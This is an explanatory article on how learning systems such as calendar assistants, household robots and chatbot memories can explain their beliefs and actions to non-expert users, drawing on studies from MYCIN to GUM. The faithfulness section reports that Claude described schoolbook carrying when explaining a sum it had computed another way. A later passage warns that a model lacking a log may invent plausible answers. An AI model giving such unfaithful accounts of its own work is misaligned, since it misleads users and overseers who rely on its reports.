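# How learning systems explain their beliefs and behaviour to non-expert users

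## What it means for a learning system to explain itself

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour changes with the data or feedback it receives. Examples include spam filters, household robots that improve at grasping cups, chatbots that keep notes on the people who talk to them, and office assistants that pick up their owners' habits. Most people who use such systems have no training in how they work. Research on explanation for these users studies how a system can explain in ordinary language what it currently treats as true and why it has just done something, and how users can check whether the explanation is right. The work draws on computer science, psychology and some philosophy, and goes back to the medical advice programs of the 1970s.

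Suppose a calendar assistant reads its user's invitations and is allowed to answer them for her. Over two months, she moved three nine o'clock meetings to the afternoon and let a fourth lapse. She never told the assistant anything about mornings, but it came to believe that she avoids morning meetings. Today, when a colleague proposed 9:30 on Thursday, the assistant sent him a polite refusal, which she then found in her sent mail.

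### Why the manual runs out

With an ordinary calendar program, she could look up the rule in the manual (say, that the program declines anything that overlaps an existing appointment), and it would hold for every copy until the next version. The assistant's manual can describe how the assistant learns, but it can't list what the assistant has learned from her, because the manufacturer wrote the manual before any of that learning happened and her colleague's copy has learned something else.

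The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, call this property "adaptiveness", meaning that a system's behaviour can change while it is in use, so the same input may produce a different result than before. Two months ago, for example, the assistant would have accepted 9:30 on a Thursday. A system can meet the legal definition of AI without being adaptive. Providers also change their products after release for technical and commercial reasons, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out, so the user may face changes that her own behaviour didn't cause.

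The location of the change depends on how the assistant works. A current assistant would probably contain a neural network, a program that turns input into output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers that govern this arithmetic are called weights. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one point while processing its input. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its strategies form during training, without anyone programming them directly, and, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts it, "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or acting in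 the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that an agent works with little or no human oversight, which is how the refusal could go out before the user had seen the invitation.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places where such an agent can keep what it has learned:

- the text currently in front of the model;
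- saved activations;
- an external store, such as a database or a file of notes;
- weights that go on changing after release.

The four differ greatly in how easy they are to inspect and edit. A person can open an external store, read an entry and change it. Saved activations are difficult to inspect and to edit fact by fact, and a lesson that has spread through the weights is hard to locate, trace to its source or delete. The belief about mornings could be stored in any of the four.

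The problem can arise even when the weights don't change. *Learning on the Job* (2026) shows that agents with frozen weights can learn from the feedback their ordinary work produces. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies agents that revise written instructions to themselves while the underlying model stays fixed, and describes how a rule from one kind of programming task can end up in the prompts for another. Similarly, a calendar assistant might apply a lesson from team meetings when a dentist offers an 8:40 appointment.

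### What MYCIN could print

Explanation was once a much easier problem. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes how MYCIN represented medical knowledge as if-then rules that came from human experts.

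*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces the kind of dialogue this allowed. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal (to determine the category of the organism), the facts it has already established, and the rule that connects them: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, for one particular family of bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, the program moves up to the next goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction, showing where an established fact came from. When the physician uses it on the result of one laboratory stain, MYCIN replies only "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

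Every rule combined items from a library of 60 primitives, and each primitive had an English template, so the program could translate any rule piece by piece. The sentence on the screen was a translation of the rule that had just run. A running record listed the rules the program had tried, which of them had failed, and why.

Even so, MYCIN could explain less than its builders expected. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes Clancey's attempt to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN did not contain that reason. Its explanation for considering one hypothesis before another would have been, at best, the order in which someone had typed in the rules.

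The calendar assistant's refusal is harder to explain, because no expert wrote a rule like "if before noon, decline". A template can translate the assistant's conclusion only if the assistant happens to store it as a readable note. Even then, someone has to establish that the note caused the refusal.

### Belief, behaviour, explanation

Calling the assistant's state a "belief" needs some defence. Philosophers ask for more than stored information. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a belief is a state with truth as its standard of correctness, which sets it apart from imagining: someone who imagines a free Thursday has made no mistake if Thursday turns out to be full. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for finding beliefs inside a language model:

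- accuracy;
- coherence;
- uniformity across subjects;
- use, meaning that the state makes a difference to what the model does.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

For users' purposes, a simpler definition is enough. A belief is a state of the system that represents something as being so and affects what the system does. This definition doesn't claim that the system is conscious. If the assistant's database holds the line "avoids mornings" but no part of the program ever reads it, the line is not a belief, because it doesn't affect what the assistant does. If the assistant drafts three possible schedules, one of which supposes a free Thursday, it doesn't thereby believe that Thursday is free, because it is only considering the possibility.

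Behaviour is whatever the system outputs or does, including omissions, such as never showing the user the invitation. An explanation is an output that tells a person what the system believes or why it behaved as it did. The literature uses terms less strictly. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and found that researchers often treat "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms.

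A non-expert user has no training in how the system works inside. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (Papagni and Koeszegi, 2022) contrasts such users with domain experts, such as rescue teams, who usually get special training before working with a robot. The physicians who used MYCIN were also domain experts. They knew what a gram stain was and could dispute a rule about it. The calendar user has no idea how the assistant arrived at its belief, but she is the best authority on whether it is true because it concerns her own life.

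She can ask about one output (why did it decline Thursday?), the system's current state (what does it now believe about me?) or the system in general (how does it pick up habits at all?). A manual can answer questions about the system in general. Zhang and colleagues report that research on explanation usually distinguishes "local" explanations of a specific result from "global" explanations of a whole model. Explanations of the current state don't fit either category very well. MYCIN did answer questions about the facts it had gathered and deduced so far, but it gathered them afresh for each patient, and it did not change the rules experts had given it. In a learning system, the current state outlasts the task, shapes later tasks and keeps changing, so a description that is accurate in March may be false by May.

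### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two separate ways, faithfulness and plausibility. The standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness can differ even for simple addition. Anthropic asked its model Claude to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had reached 95. Claude described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. When the researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. (Their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, even on short prompts.)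 They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately. The schoolbook answer is therefore plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every number the network computed would be entirely faithful but useless to anyone who wanted to know how Claude adds. MYCIN's explanation "because of the order of the rules" has nearly the same defect.

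A plausible but unfaithful answer is the main concern for the calendar user. Suppose the assistant says it declined a meeting to protect her quiet work hours. She finds this sensible and removes the quiet hours, but the next week the assistant declines another morning meeting. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in that situation.

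People cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how a model works by reading it more carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so their judgement of it measures plausibility. An explanation can also help users perform better without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would perform well, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decides.

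No explanation can be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and any simplification will be wrong on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. By that standard, language models' explanations of themselves have real value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the addition result, because a model's explanation can help predict its answer and still misdescribe how it reached that answer.

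Papagni and Koeszegi use "plausible" differently, for an explanation that robot and user have settled on together in a given context. They make this the goal of explaining, arguing that perfect explanations do not exist and that people look for a likely story more than an exact one. Such an explanation may be enough when a library robot recommends a novel, but a user who wants to change what the system does next needs the actual cause. Papagni and Koeszegi still have a point about comprehension, which faithfulness alone does not provide. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts utility as a further quality, meaning whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

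### What the calendar user might want to know

She has one refusal in her sent mail and, so far, no account of it. Users of CALO, an earlier office assistant that learned on the job, had questions of much the same sort. Hers might include these:

- Why did the assistant decline this meeting? Was it the hour, the colleague, or something else in the invitation?
- What exactly does it believe about her mornings? Every day, or only Thursdays? Before ten, or before noon?
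- Did she tell it so at some point, or did it work this out, and from what?
- How sure is it, and how sure does it have to be before it acts without asking?
- Has it declined other meetings for the same reason?
- What did it tell the colleague?
- Would it have declined if the invitation had come from her manager?
- If she corrects it, will the correction last, and will it then accept everything at 8 a.m.?
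- How much of her calendar can she safely leave to it? (Her trust would ideally be high where the assistant is reliable and low where it is not.)
- And how can she tell whether any of the answers are true, short of going back through two months of appointments herself?

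## What users ask a learning system

CALO was an office assistant program built in the 2000s at SRI International, a research institute in California. It helped with email, meetings and tasks, and was supposed to improve by learning from its user. Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, wanted to know what would make people trust such a program, so they interviewed 14 people who had been using CALO in their own work.

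### Four questions for CALO

Each interview followed a script of 40 questions. At one point the interviewer asked what participants would have liked to ask CALO. They came up with 34 questions, and four of these recurred so often that they made up 16 of the 34:

- What are you doing?
- Why did you do that?
- When will you finish?
- What sources did you use?

CALO was built to learn, but none of the four questions was about what it had learned. A manager could ask a new human assistant the same questions on the first day.

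Participants also rated nine types of question, which Glass and colleagues had adapted from an earlier catalogue for designers of software help systems. They included how to do something, what kinds of task the program can handle, what the user has already done, and what is happening and why. No type was a general favourite. People gave high ratings to the kinds of question they had run into themselves, so the ratings partly reflect each person's recent problems. For example, newcomers wanted to ask "how do I do this?", while people who already knew the interface had little use for that question.

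From the interviews as a whole, Glass and colleagues drew eight themes that affected trust:

- usability, because the prototype was hard to use;
- being ignored, the feeling that CALO took people's input and then did something else;
- context-sensitive questions, meaning questions that fit what has just happened;
- the granularity of feedback, or how much detail people wanted;
- transparency, or being able to see what the system is doing;
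- provenance, or where its information came from;
- expectations, which people brought with them and CALO did not always meet;
- autonomy and verification, or how far people would let CALO act alone if they could check its work.

The feeling of being ignored is the one most closely tied to learning. An ordinary program shows the result of a correction at once or not at all, but a user who corrects a learning system may have to wait for the next similar case to find out whether it has learned from the correction. The calendar user will face this uncertainty if she tells her assistant that mornings are fine.

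Glass and colleagues conclude that explanations could address most of the trust concerns their participants raised. Their study doesn't establish this, because they recorded what people said they wanted and didn't compare CALO users who got explanations with those who didn't. All the participants also worked at SRI, and several had helped build CALO. People who build software know that a program has sources and might be stuck halfway through a task, so questions like "what sources did you use?" come more easily to them than to most office workers. The study is good evidence that people ask these questions but poor evidence of how often, because with only 34 questions in total, two or three more interviews could have changed the ranking.

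### A hundred people watch a robot

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study with members of the public. They recruited 100 people online, only four of whom had ever programmed a robot. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding shirts or feeding a cat, and read two written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each scenario, they wrote two questions about what the robot had just done and two broader ones about its task and behaviour, then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer them.

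This produced 1,893 usable questions, which one researcher sorted into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them. The nine largest categories were these:

| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | Did you power off the washing machine? |
| What it is able to do | 12.6% | Can you wash the dishes for me too? |
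| How well the task went | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you bump into the bed? |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | How does the robot know when the food is ready? |
| Its "mental state" | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
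| Potential problems | about 6% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |

The remaining three categories cover how the robot made a decision, what it will do next, and technical matters such as its battery.

Most of these questions were basic, and people mainly wanted to know what had happened. This was more common when they hadn't watched the robot. Details of its actions made up 36% of the questions about the written reports, compared with 16% for the videos. The calendar user is in a similar position to the readers of the reports, because the assistant acted while she was elsewhere and left only one line in her sent mail.

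The importance ratings follow a different order. Questions about potential problems scored highest, at 4.01, and questions about how the robot knew something also scored high. "Why" questions came second to last, at 3.58, and questions about mental states came last, at 3.53.

The gaps between question categories are real but small. No category averaged below 3.5, which is unsurprising given that people were rating questions they had just thought of themselves. The typical spread between people in how generously they rated was 0.58 points, larger than the 0.43-point gap between the top category and "why". Participants with warmer attitudes to robots gave higher ratings overall. A designer would probably learn more about how much a given user cares about explanations by asking her than by looking up the category of her question.

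Questions also varied with users' experience of robots. Wachowiak and colleagues compared the 76 participants who rated their own experience as low with the other 24. Details of what the robot did made up 23.3% of the novices' questions and 15.7% of the experienced group's, while the state of the surroundings made up 9.8% and 3.1%. The experienced group asked more about potential problems and about how the robot makes decisions. That group was small, but the pattern is plausible because it takes some familiarity with robots to think of asking about problems such as a dropped object.

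### The disagreement about "why"

CALO's users often raised the question "why did you do that?" without being prompted, but the robot viewers ranked "why" near the bottom in importance. Much of the research on explanation is about answering "why", so it matters which result to believe.

The CALO and robot results conflict less than they seem to, because the CALO result is a count of questions and the robot result is a rating. By count, "why" questions were the fourth-largest of twelve categories in the robot study.

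The robot study also uses narrower categories. "How did you know the food was ready?" and "How did you decide where each toy should go?" each have their own category, although either could easily have been a "why" question in conversation. "How did you know" was among the most valued categories, and it is close to what CALO's users wanted when they asked about sources. Some of what CALO's users meant by "why" may therefore fall under a different, highly rated category in the robot study.

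The biggest difference, though, is probably surprise. CALO's users had worked with a prototype that did odd things to their own email and meetings. The robot viewers watched clips of about half a minute, cut from developers' public demonstrations, in which somebody else's robot mostly did what it should. The robot dataset counts both "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" and "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" as "why" questions, but the answer to the first matters less.

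For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what users of their AI products wanted to know. The interviewees often ranked the need to understand a particular decision at or near the top, and it came up for every product. Users tended to ask about a decision after something unexpected happened. One designer said users ask how the system got an answer when "all of a sudden" it is one they weren't expecting.

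The same study shows that people use the answer to decide what to do next. When a supply-chain tool predicts a late delivery, for example, the user can do nothing if the cause is the weather, but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call. Someone watching a stranger's robot fold a shirt has no such decision to make.

On this account, "why" questions matter a great deal to someone who has just been surprised and has to act on it, but rather little to an onlooker. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied the surprise while keeping everything else fixed. Wachowiak and colleagues suspect that first-time users ask what a robot can do, while people who have lived with one ask about behaviour that is unusual for it. They list repeated use and robot errors as topics for future study.

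### Two lists of question types

Researchers have tried to sort users' questions into general types. Lim and Dey (2009), in *Assessing demand for intelligibility in context-aware applications*, studied software that responds to its user's situation, such as a phone that silences itself when its owner is in a meeting. They showed people scenarios and grouped the questions people asked. Some types concern what goes into the system and what comes out. Others concern how it works: why, why not, how, what if, and what else it could do. Two more are certainty (how sure is it?) and control (how can I change it?).

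Liao and colleagues started from the other end. They surveyed the explanations that existing algorithms could produce and wrote down the questions that each could answer. This gave nine categories:

- the system's input, meaning mainly the data it was trained on;
- its output;
- its performance;
- how it works overall;
- why it gave a particular result;
- why it did not give a different one;
- what it would do if something changed;
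- what would have to change to get a different result;
- what could change without affecting the result.

The two lists overlap heavily, partly because Liao and colleagues drew on Lim and Dey's work. The main difference is in the last two categories, which exist because researchers had already invented algorithms to answer those questions. The nine categories do not include control. An algorithm that explains a fixed model cannot help a user who wants the model to behave differently.

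Liao and colleagues then used the interviews to test their list, which they had built from the available algorithms. They found 170 user questions in the transcripts, of which 124 fitted the list's nine categories and 46 did not. They set aside 22 of the 46 as too specific to one product. Some of the remaining 24 were about what a term meant or what had happened to other users. The group they call critical was specific to learning systems, and was about how and why the system will change and how the user can change it.

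The interviews also appear to conflict with the robot study over performance, because the two groups had different things in mind. The designers repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, but they were thinking of accuracy figures. One of them reported that users shown a confidence score "struggle to really understand" whether it means the system will do what they want. Questions about how well a task went were the third most common in the robot data, and these concerned specific results, such as whether the chicken was cooked. Liao and colleagues make nearly the same point when they write that information about performance should help users judge whether it is good enough for their purpose.

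These are the designers' reports of what users ask, as Liao and colleagues note. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), which tests and extends the list, found only a few papers that had used the list to study what actual users need. One of those surveyed 20 users of a bird-identification app.

Vorm, in *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, asked potential users directly what they would want to know, though they were graduate students in human-computer interaction and the systems were imaginary. The students read five scenarios, including one about a cancer-treatment adviser and one about a service that recommends restaurants based on a person's browsing history, and wrote down what they would ask before following the system's advice. Several of their questions were about what the system knew or assumed about its user, such as "Precisely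 what information about me does the system know?" and "What does the system think is MY level of acceptable risk?" Such questions are unlikely to arise when a program stores nothing about its user, or when someone is watching a video of a robot that belongs to nobody in particular. The students also thought that demand for transparency would depend on the stakes, the user's role, and how heavily the system relied on outside data. For systems that relied on it heavily, they most wanted to know about the data itself.

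### What an answer requires

These lists sort questions by wording or topic, but someone building a system to answer them needs to know where each answer will come from. The four main sources are documentation written in advance, a log of what the system did, the system's current state, and a prediction of what it would do. The examples in the middle column below come from the CALO interviews, the robot dataset and Vorm's scenarios.

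| What the answer requires | Questions from the studies | The calendar user's version |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | How do you see the objects around you? | How do you pick up habits? |
| A log | What sources did you use? Did you power off the washing machine? | What did you tell my colleague? |
| The current state | What are you doing? What information about me do you have? | What do you believe about my mornings? |
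| A prediction | When will you finish? What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | Would you decline if my manager asked? |

Documentation covers the least of what users ask. A manual can explain the general mechanism and abilities that stay fixed, but it can't answer any of the four questions that CALO's users raised most. Wachowiak and colleagues note that a robot can answer "can you do this?" either from a list that someone has written into it or from a model that predicts which tasks it can manage. The list is adequate only until the robot learns something, after which it needs the model.

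Simple questions about what happened are the most common ones in the robot data, and a system can answer them from a log if the log already contains the answer. A robot can't answer "Did the dishes look rinsed when you put them in the dishwasher?" if it kept no record of how they looked, and looking into the dishwasher afterwards won't help. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a robot might even have to take extra actions during a task, such as checking where an object is, just so it can answer questions later. They also warn that if a language model gives the answers and the log is missing, it may make up a plausible one. The same danger exists for agents that work through long tasks on a computer.

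Questions about the current state, such as "what are you doing?", are often easy to answer. How hard it is to report a belief depends on where the system stores it. A learning system's state also changes, so its state today may not be the one that produced yesterday's action. Suppose that on Tuesday the calendar assistant declines the Thursday meeting, and on Wednesday the user accepts two early calls, which weakens the assistant's belief about mornings. If she asks on Friday why it declined, an accurate report of its current belief gives the wrong answer. The assistant can explain Tuesday's action correctly only if the log includes what it believed that day.

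Predictions raise a similar problem. "Would you have declined if my manager had asked?" could refer to the assistant as it was on Tuesday or as it is now. For a fixed program the two are the same, and anyone can find the answer by running it again with the manager's name in the invitation. But a learning system may have changed since Tuesday, so a re-run on Friday tests Friday's version. That helps if the user wants to know what the assistant will do next week, but finding out what it would have done on Tuesday requires a saved copy of the earlier version.

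"Why" questions are hard partly because they draw on several of these at once. The log may include the system's inputs when it acted, but people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. In the robot data, 28% of the "why" questions name one, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?", and research on human explanation suggests that the others often imply one. One of IBM's designers had this problem with LIME, a widely used method that scores how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction. LIME could attribute a prediction that a pair of jeans would sell badly to their boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. The system would have to make another prediction to answer that, so a record of the first is not enough.

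Questions about how well a task went don't fit neatly into any of the four. A log can show how long the robot took and at what temperature it cooked. Wachowiak and colleagues observe that judging whether this was good also requires knowing what the user expected and how well the robot usually does. The calendar user might find an assistant that wrongly declines one meeting in fifty excellent or intolerable, and the log doesn't show which.

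### Questions that people don't ask

Designers who build answers only to the most common questions can miss some that users value highly. In the robot data, questions about potential problems made up only about 6% of the total, but the people who asked them rated them more highly than any other kind. Those ratings come only from people who had thought of such a question, so they don't show how much everyone else would value the answer. Still, a homeowner who never wondered what her robot does when it drops a glass would probably like to know.

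Users leave some questions unasked partly because they lack experience, as the comparison between novices and experienced users suggests, and partly because they have never seen a system answer them. The IBM designers could recall only three user questions about what the system would do under different conditions, and few commercial products let users explore this. Once the interviewers described such a feature, though, several designers saw a use for it, such as letting supply-chain managers try out scenarios before they commit to one. Liao and colleagues draw on Lim and Dey's work to suggest that people may start to want a kind of explanation once they know it exists.

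What-if questions are not always valuable. Vorm's students gave "What if I decline?" their lowest overall preference. Declining a restaurant recommendation has no real consequences, so the answer hardly matters, whereas a robot that drops things can break them.

What people think they are talking to also limits what they ask. Raza, Vitale and colleagues (2022), in *An in-the-wild study to find type of questions people ask*, put a question-answering robot in front of visitors at a university open event. Almost nobody asked it about the place or the event, the questions a human receptionist would get. Visitors asked about its preferences, opinions and feelings. The household-robot dataset contains few such personal questions, but Wachowiak and colleagues had told their participants to leave out general chat, so the two results are compatible. Without such instructions, people may treat a talking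 machine as a curiosity before they expect it to account for its behaviour.

Asking also takes time that users may not have. According to one IBM designer, busy doctors will not stop work to read about an AI system, though they would probably like some confirmation of how it reaches its decisions. And users can't ask about an event they don't know happened. If the calendar assistant had hidden the invitation without replying, its user would not have known to ask about it.

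Better interviewing can recover some of these questions. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared two focus groups, 18 interviews and an online survey of 188 people. The survey collected the most needs overall, but with much repetition, while interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs for the time spent. Participants also came up with more needs, and a wider variety, when they answered freely before seeing a list of possible needs. A list shown at the start can narrow what people think of. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) adds two follow-ups, asking users why they would ask a question and what a good answer would look like. The second would have helped Wachowiak and colleagues, who could not always tell whether a question like "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" was about the robot's abilities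 or about the forks.

Participants may overstate their needs when prompted, because agreeing that an answer would be useful takes no effort. Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, avoided this problem by building a chatbot that replied to questions about a model predicting who would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. They collected more than 1,000 conversations, which show the questions people wanted answered enough to type, but leave out any that did not occur to them.

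A system can also suggest questions to the user. *Probably Asked Questions* (Bader) describes this approach for rooms full of connected devices, such as a meeting room with several projectors and screens. The system uses the current situation and the user's likely intentions to predict what she might want to know, then offers her a short list of questions with answers. The calendar assistant could show clickable questions beside each refusal it sends, such as "What else have I declined this month?" and "What do I believe about your mornings?" The user would no longer have to think of the questions herself, but she would rely on the assistant's designers to include the awkward ones.

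## Beliefs that are stored in readable form, and how users correct them

If a calendar assistant keeps its beliefs in a database or a file of notes, it can answer "What do you believe about my mornings?" by showing the user the relevant entry. The entry might be something the user said, something the assistant concluded, or a number it calculated, and each kind can be wrong in a different way.

### A fact, an inference and an estimate

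Suppose a user once typed "I pick up my son at three on Thursdays". The assistant only has to store that fact, but it has to infer other beliefs from her behaviour. Suppose that over two months she received 12 invitations to meetings before noon and declined 9 of them, counting the meetings she moved and the one invitation she let lapse. From this record the assistant can estimate how likely she is to decline the next morning invitation. It can also infer that she avoids morning meetings.

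The simplest estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, but raw proportions are unreliable when there are few cases. After a single refusal, the same method would have put the chance of another at 100%. A common remedy is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every refusal rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any invitation arrives. After *d* refusals in *n* invitations, the expected rate is then (*d* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if the record contained one extra refusal and one extra acceptance. For the calendar user this gives (9 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 0.71. On the same assumptions, there is a 95% chance that her true rate is between 0.46 and 0.91, so twelve invitations still leave a lot of doubt.

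The assistant could put this into words: "I think you prefer to avoid morning meetings. You never told me so, but you declined 9 of the 12 you were offered in the past two months, and I think there's about a 70% chance you would decline the next one." This gives the belief, its basis and its strength, and she can dispute each separately. Two of the nine declined meetings might be duplicates, or she might have had physiotherapy at 9 a.m. all spring, in which case the count is right but the inference is wrong. The 0.71 is the chance that she will decline the next meeting, not the chance that she prefers to avoid morning meetings.

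The estimate also depends on the assistant's choice of "before noon" as the category. If she declined everything before ten and accepted everything at eleven, 0.71 is too low for the earlier meetings and too high for the later ones. The estimate goes out of date quickly, too. If she accepts two morning calls on Wednesday, it falls to 10/16, or about 0.63. An assistant that declines on its own whenever the estimate is above 0.7 would refuse a 9:30 meeting on Tuesday but not decline the same invitation on Friday.

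*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs), describes memory and inference as two successive steps. The first extracts facts, called memories, from what the user wrote. The second draws conclusions from these memories that the user never stated. If Alice asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave, the request can become a memory. Any conclusions about her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health would be inferences.

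Commercial chatbots store both what users said and what the system inferred about them as "memory". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from chat histories donated by 80 ChatGPT users. Only 4% followed a recognisable request to remember or forget something. A language model compared each memory with everything the user had written and classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files, which the model had no access to. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but reads like something the user said.

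Mistakes of this kind may also spread. Dash and colleagues found that memories shared more wording with the user's history when that history included earlier memories, and they suggest that old memories influence new ones. The evidence is weak, because a longer history will contain more of the same words anyway. But if old memories do influence new ones, a guess about Nirvana could later serve as evidence for a broader guess about the user's taste.

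### How a written profile is built

Recommender systems often describe each customer with a long list of numbers that the customer can't interpret. A written profile describes the customer in words, such as "likes slow crime dramas, avoids horror". The customer can edit the profile, and a language model can use it to choose films. The hard part is writing an accurate profile from the customer's behaviour.

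*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes GUM, a system that tries to form readable beliefs about a user from almost anything they do on a computer. It takes screenshots while the user works, and a model transcribes them into "observations". A language model writes out what the observations suggest about the user, then writes short statements called "propositions". For example, when someone opens a wedding invitation, it might write "User is invited to friend's wedding" and "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding". It also rates its confidence in each proposition (1.0 and 0.4 in this example) and how quickly the proposition will go stale. GUM stores each proposition with the supporting observations and reasoning.

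When a new proposition resembles an old one, GUM rewrites the old one to take account of both. In the paper's example, GUM has stored the proposition that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After the user sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, GUM changes the proposition to say that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes". This is a stronger claim than either of the old ones, yet GUM raises its confidence to 10. By comparison, two more refusals would raise the calendar estimate only from 0.71 to 0.75. GUM's confidence is a language model's judgement and isn't calculated from a count, so only testing can show whether it is meaningful.

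In one test, 18 people gave GUM 200 of their own emails each and judged a sample of the propositions it wrote. They rated 76% as correct. GUM's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.17. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. A system that gave every proposition a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18, only slightly worse than GUM, though the paper calls GUM well calibrated. In a second test, five people let GUM watch their screens for five days. Its accuracy was 79% and its Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every proposition a confidence of 50%. Most of the error came from ratings that were too low, so a low rating next to a statement is little reason to think it false.

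The stored evidence may be more useful to a user than the confidence score. One participant found a wrong statement about their interests, which GUM had inferred from a phishing email with fairly high confidence. Nobody could tell from the statement alone where it came from, but a link to the email would make the cause of the mistake clear at once.

Other systems go further beyond the evidence. The system in *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups a person's observed actions, infers a motive for each group, and then repeats the process on the motives. Raters found the results deeper than GUM's (1.17 against –0.37 on a scale from –3 to 3) but somewhat less accurate on average (1.30 against 1.72). The calendar user can check "declined 9 of 12" against her calendar, but she would find it much harder to check "turns down mornings because she worries about being unprepared",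 and she may not know herself whether it is true.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

Users rarely see such conclusions, so Monteiro and colleagues built a tool called the Reflective Layer to show them. A participant uploads an exported ChatGPT history. A language model, following a procedure adapted from GUM, extracts observations from the messages and links each observation to its source. It then draws inferences in six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In the paper's example, a user wakes with a fever, asks for help with a sick-leave note and offers to send a client some work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

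The model also gives each inference a sensitivity score based on the type of information, the setting in which the user shared it, what people would normally expect to happen to it, and the harm it could do.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their own results for about 15 minutes. Each then rated 12 inferences, one they chose from each category and the most sensitive of the others. One person had too few inferences about relationships, which left 215 ratings. People were mostly interested. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

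One of the two sources of discomfort was misrepresentation, and 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One person had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool recorded a detail of the job as a fact about the applicant. Another had asked for something once, and the tool described it as a habit.

The other source was a mismatch with what people expected the system to know or do. Fifteen inferences were accurate but still made people uncomfortable, often because they concerned emotional matters, identity or unpublished work. People also thought some accurate inferences were about things the system shouldn't know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

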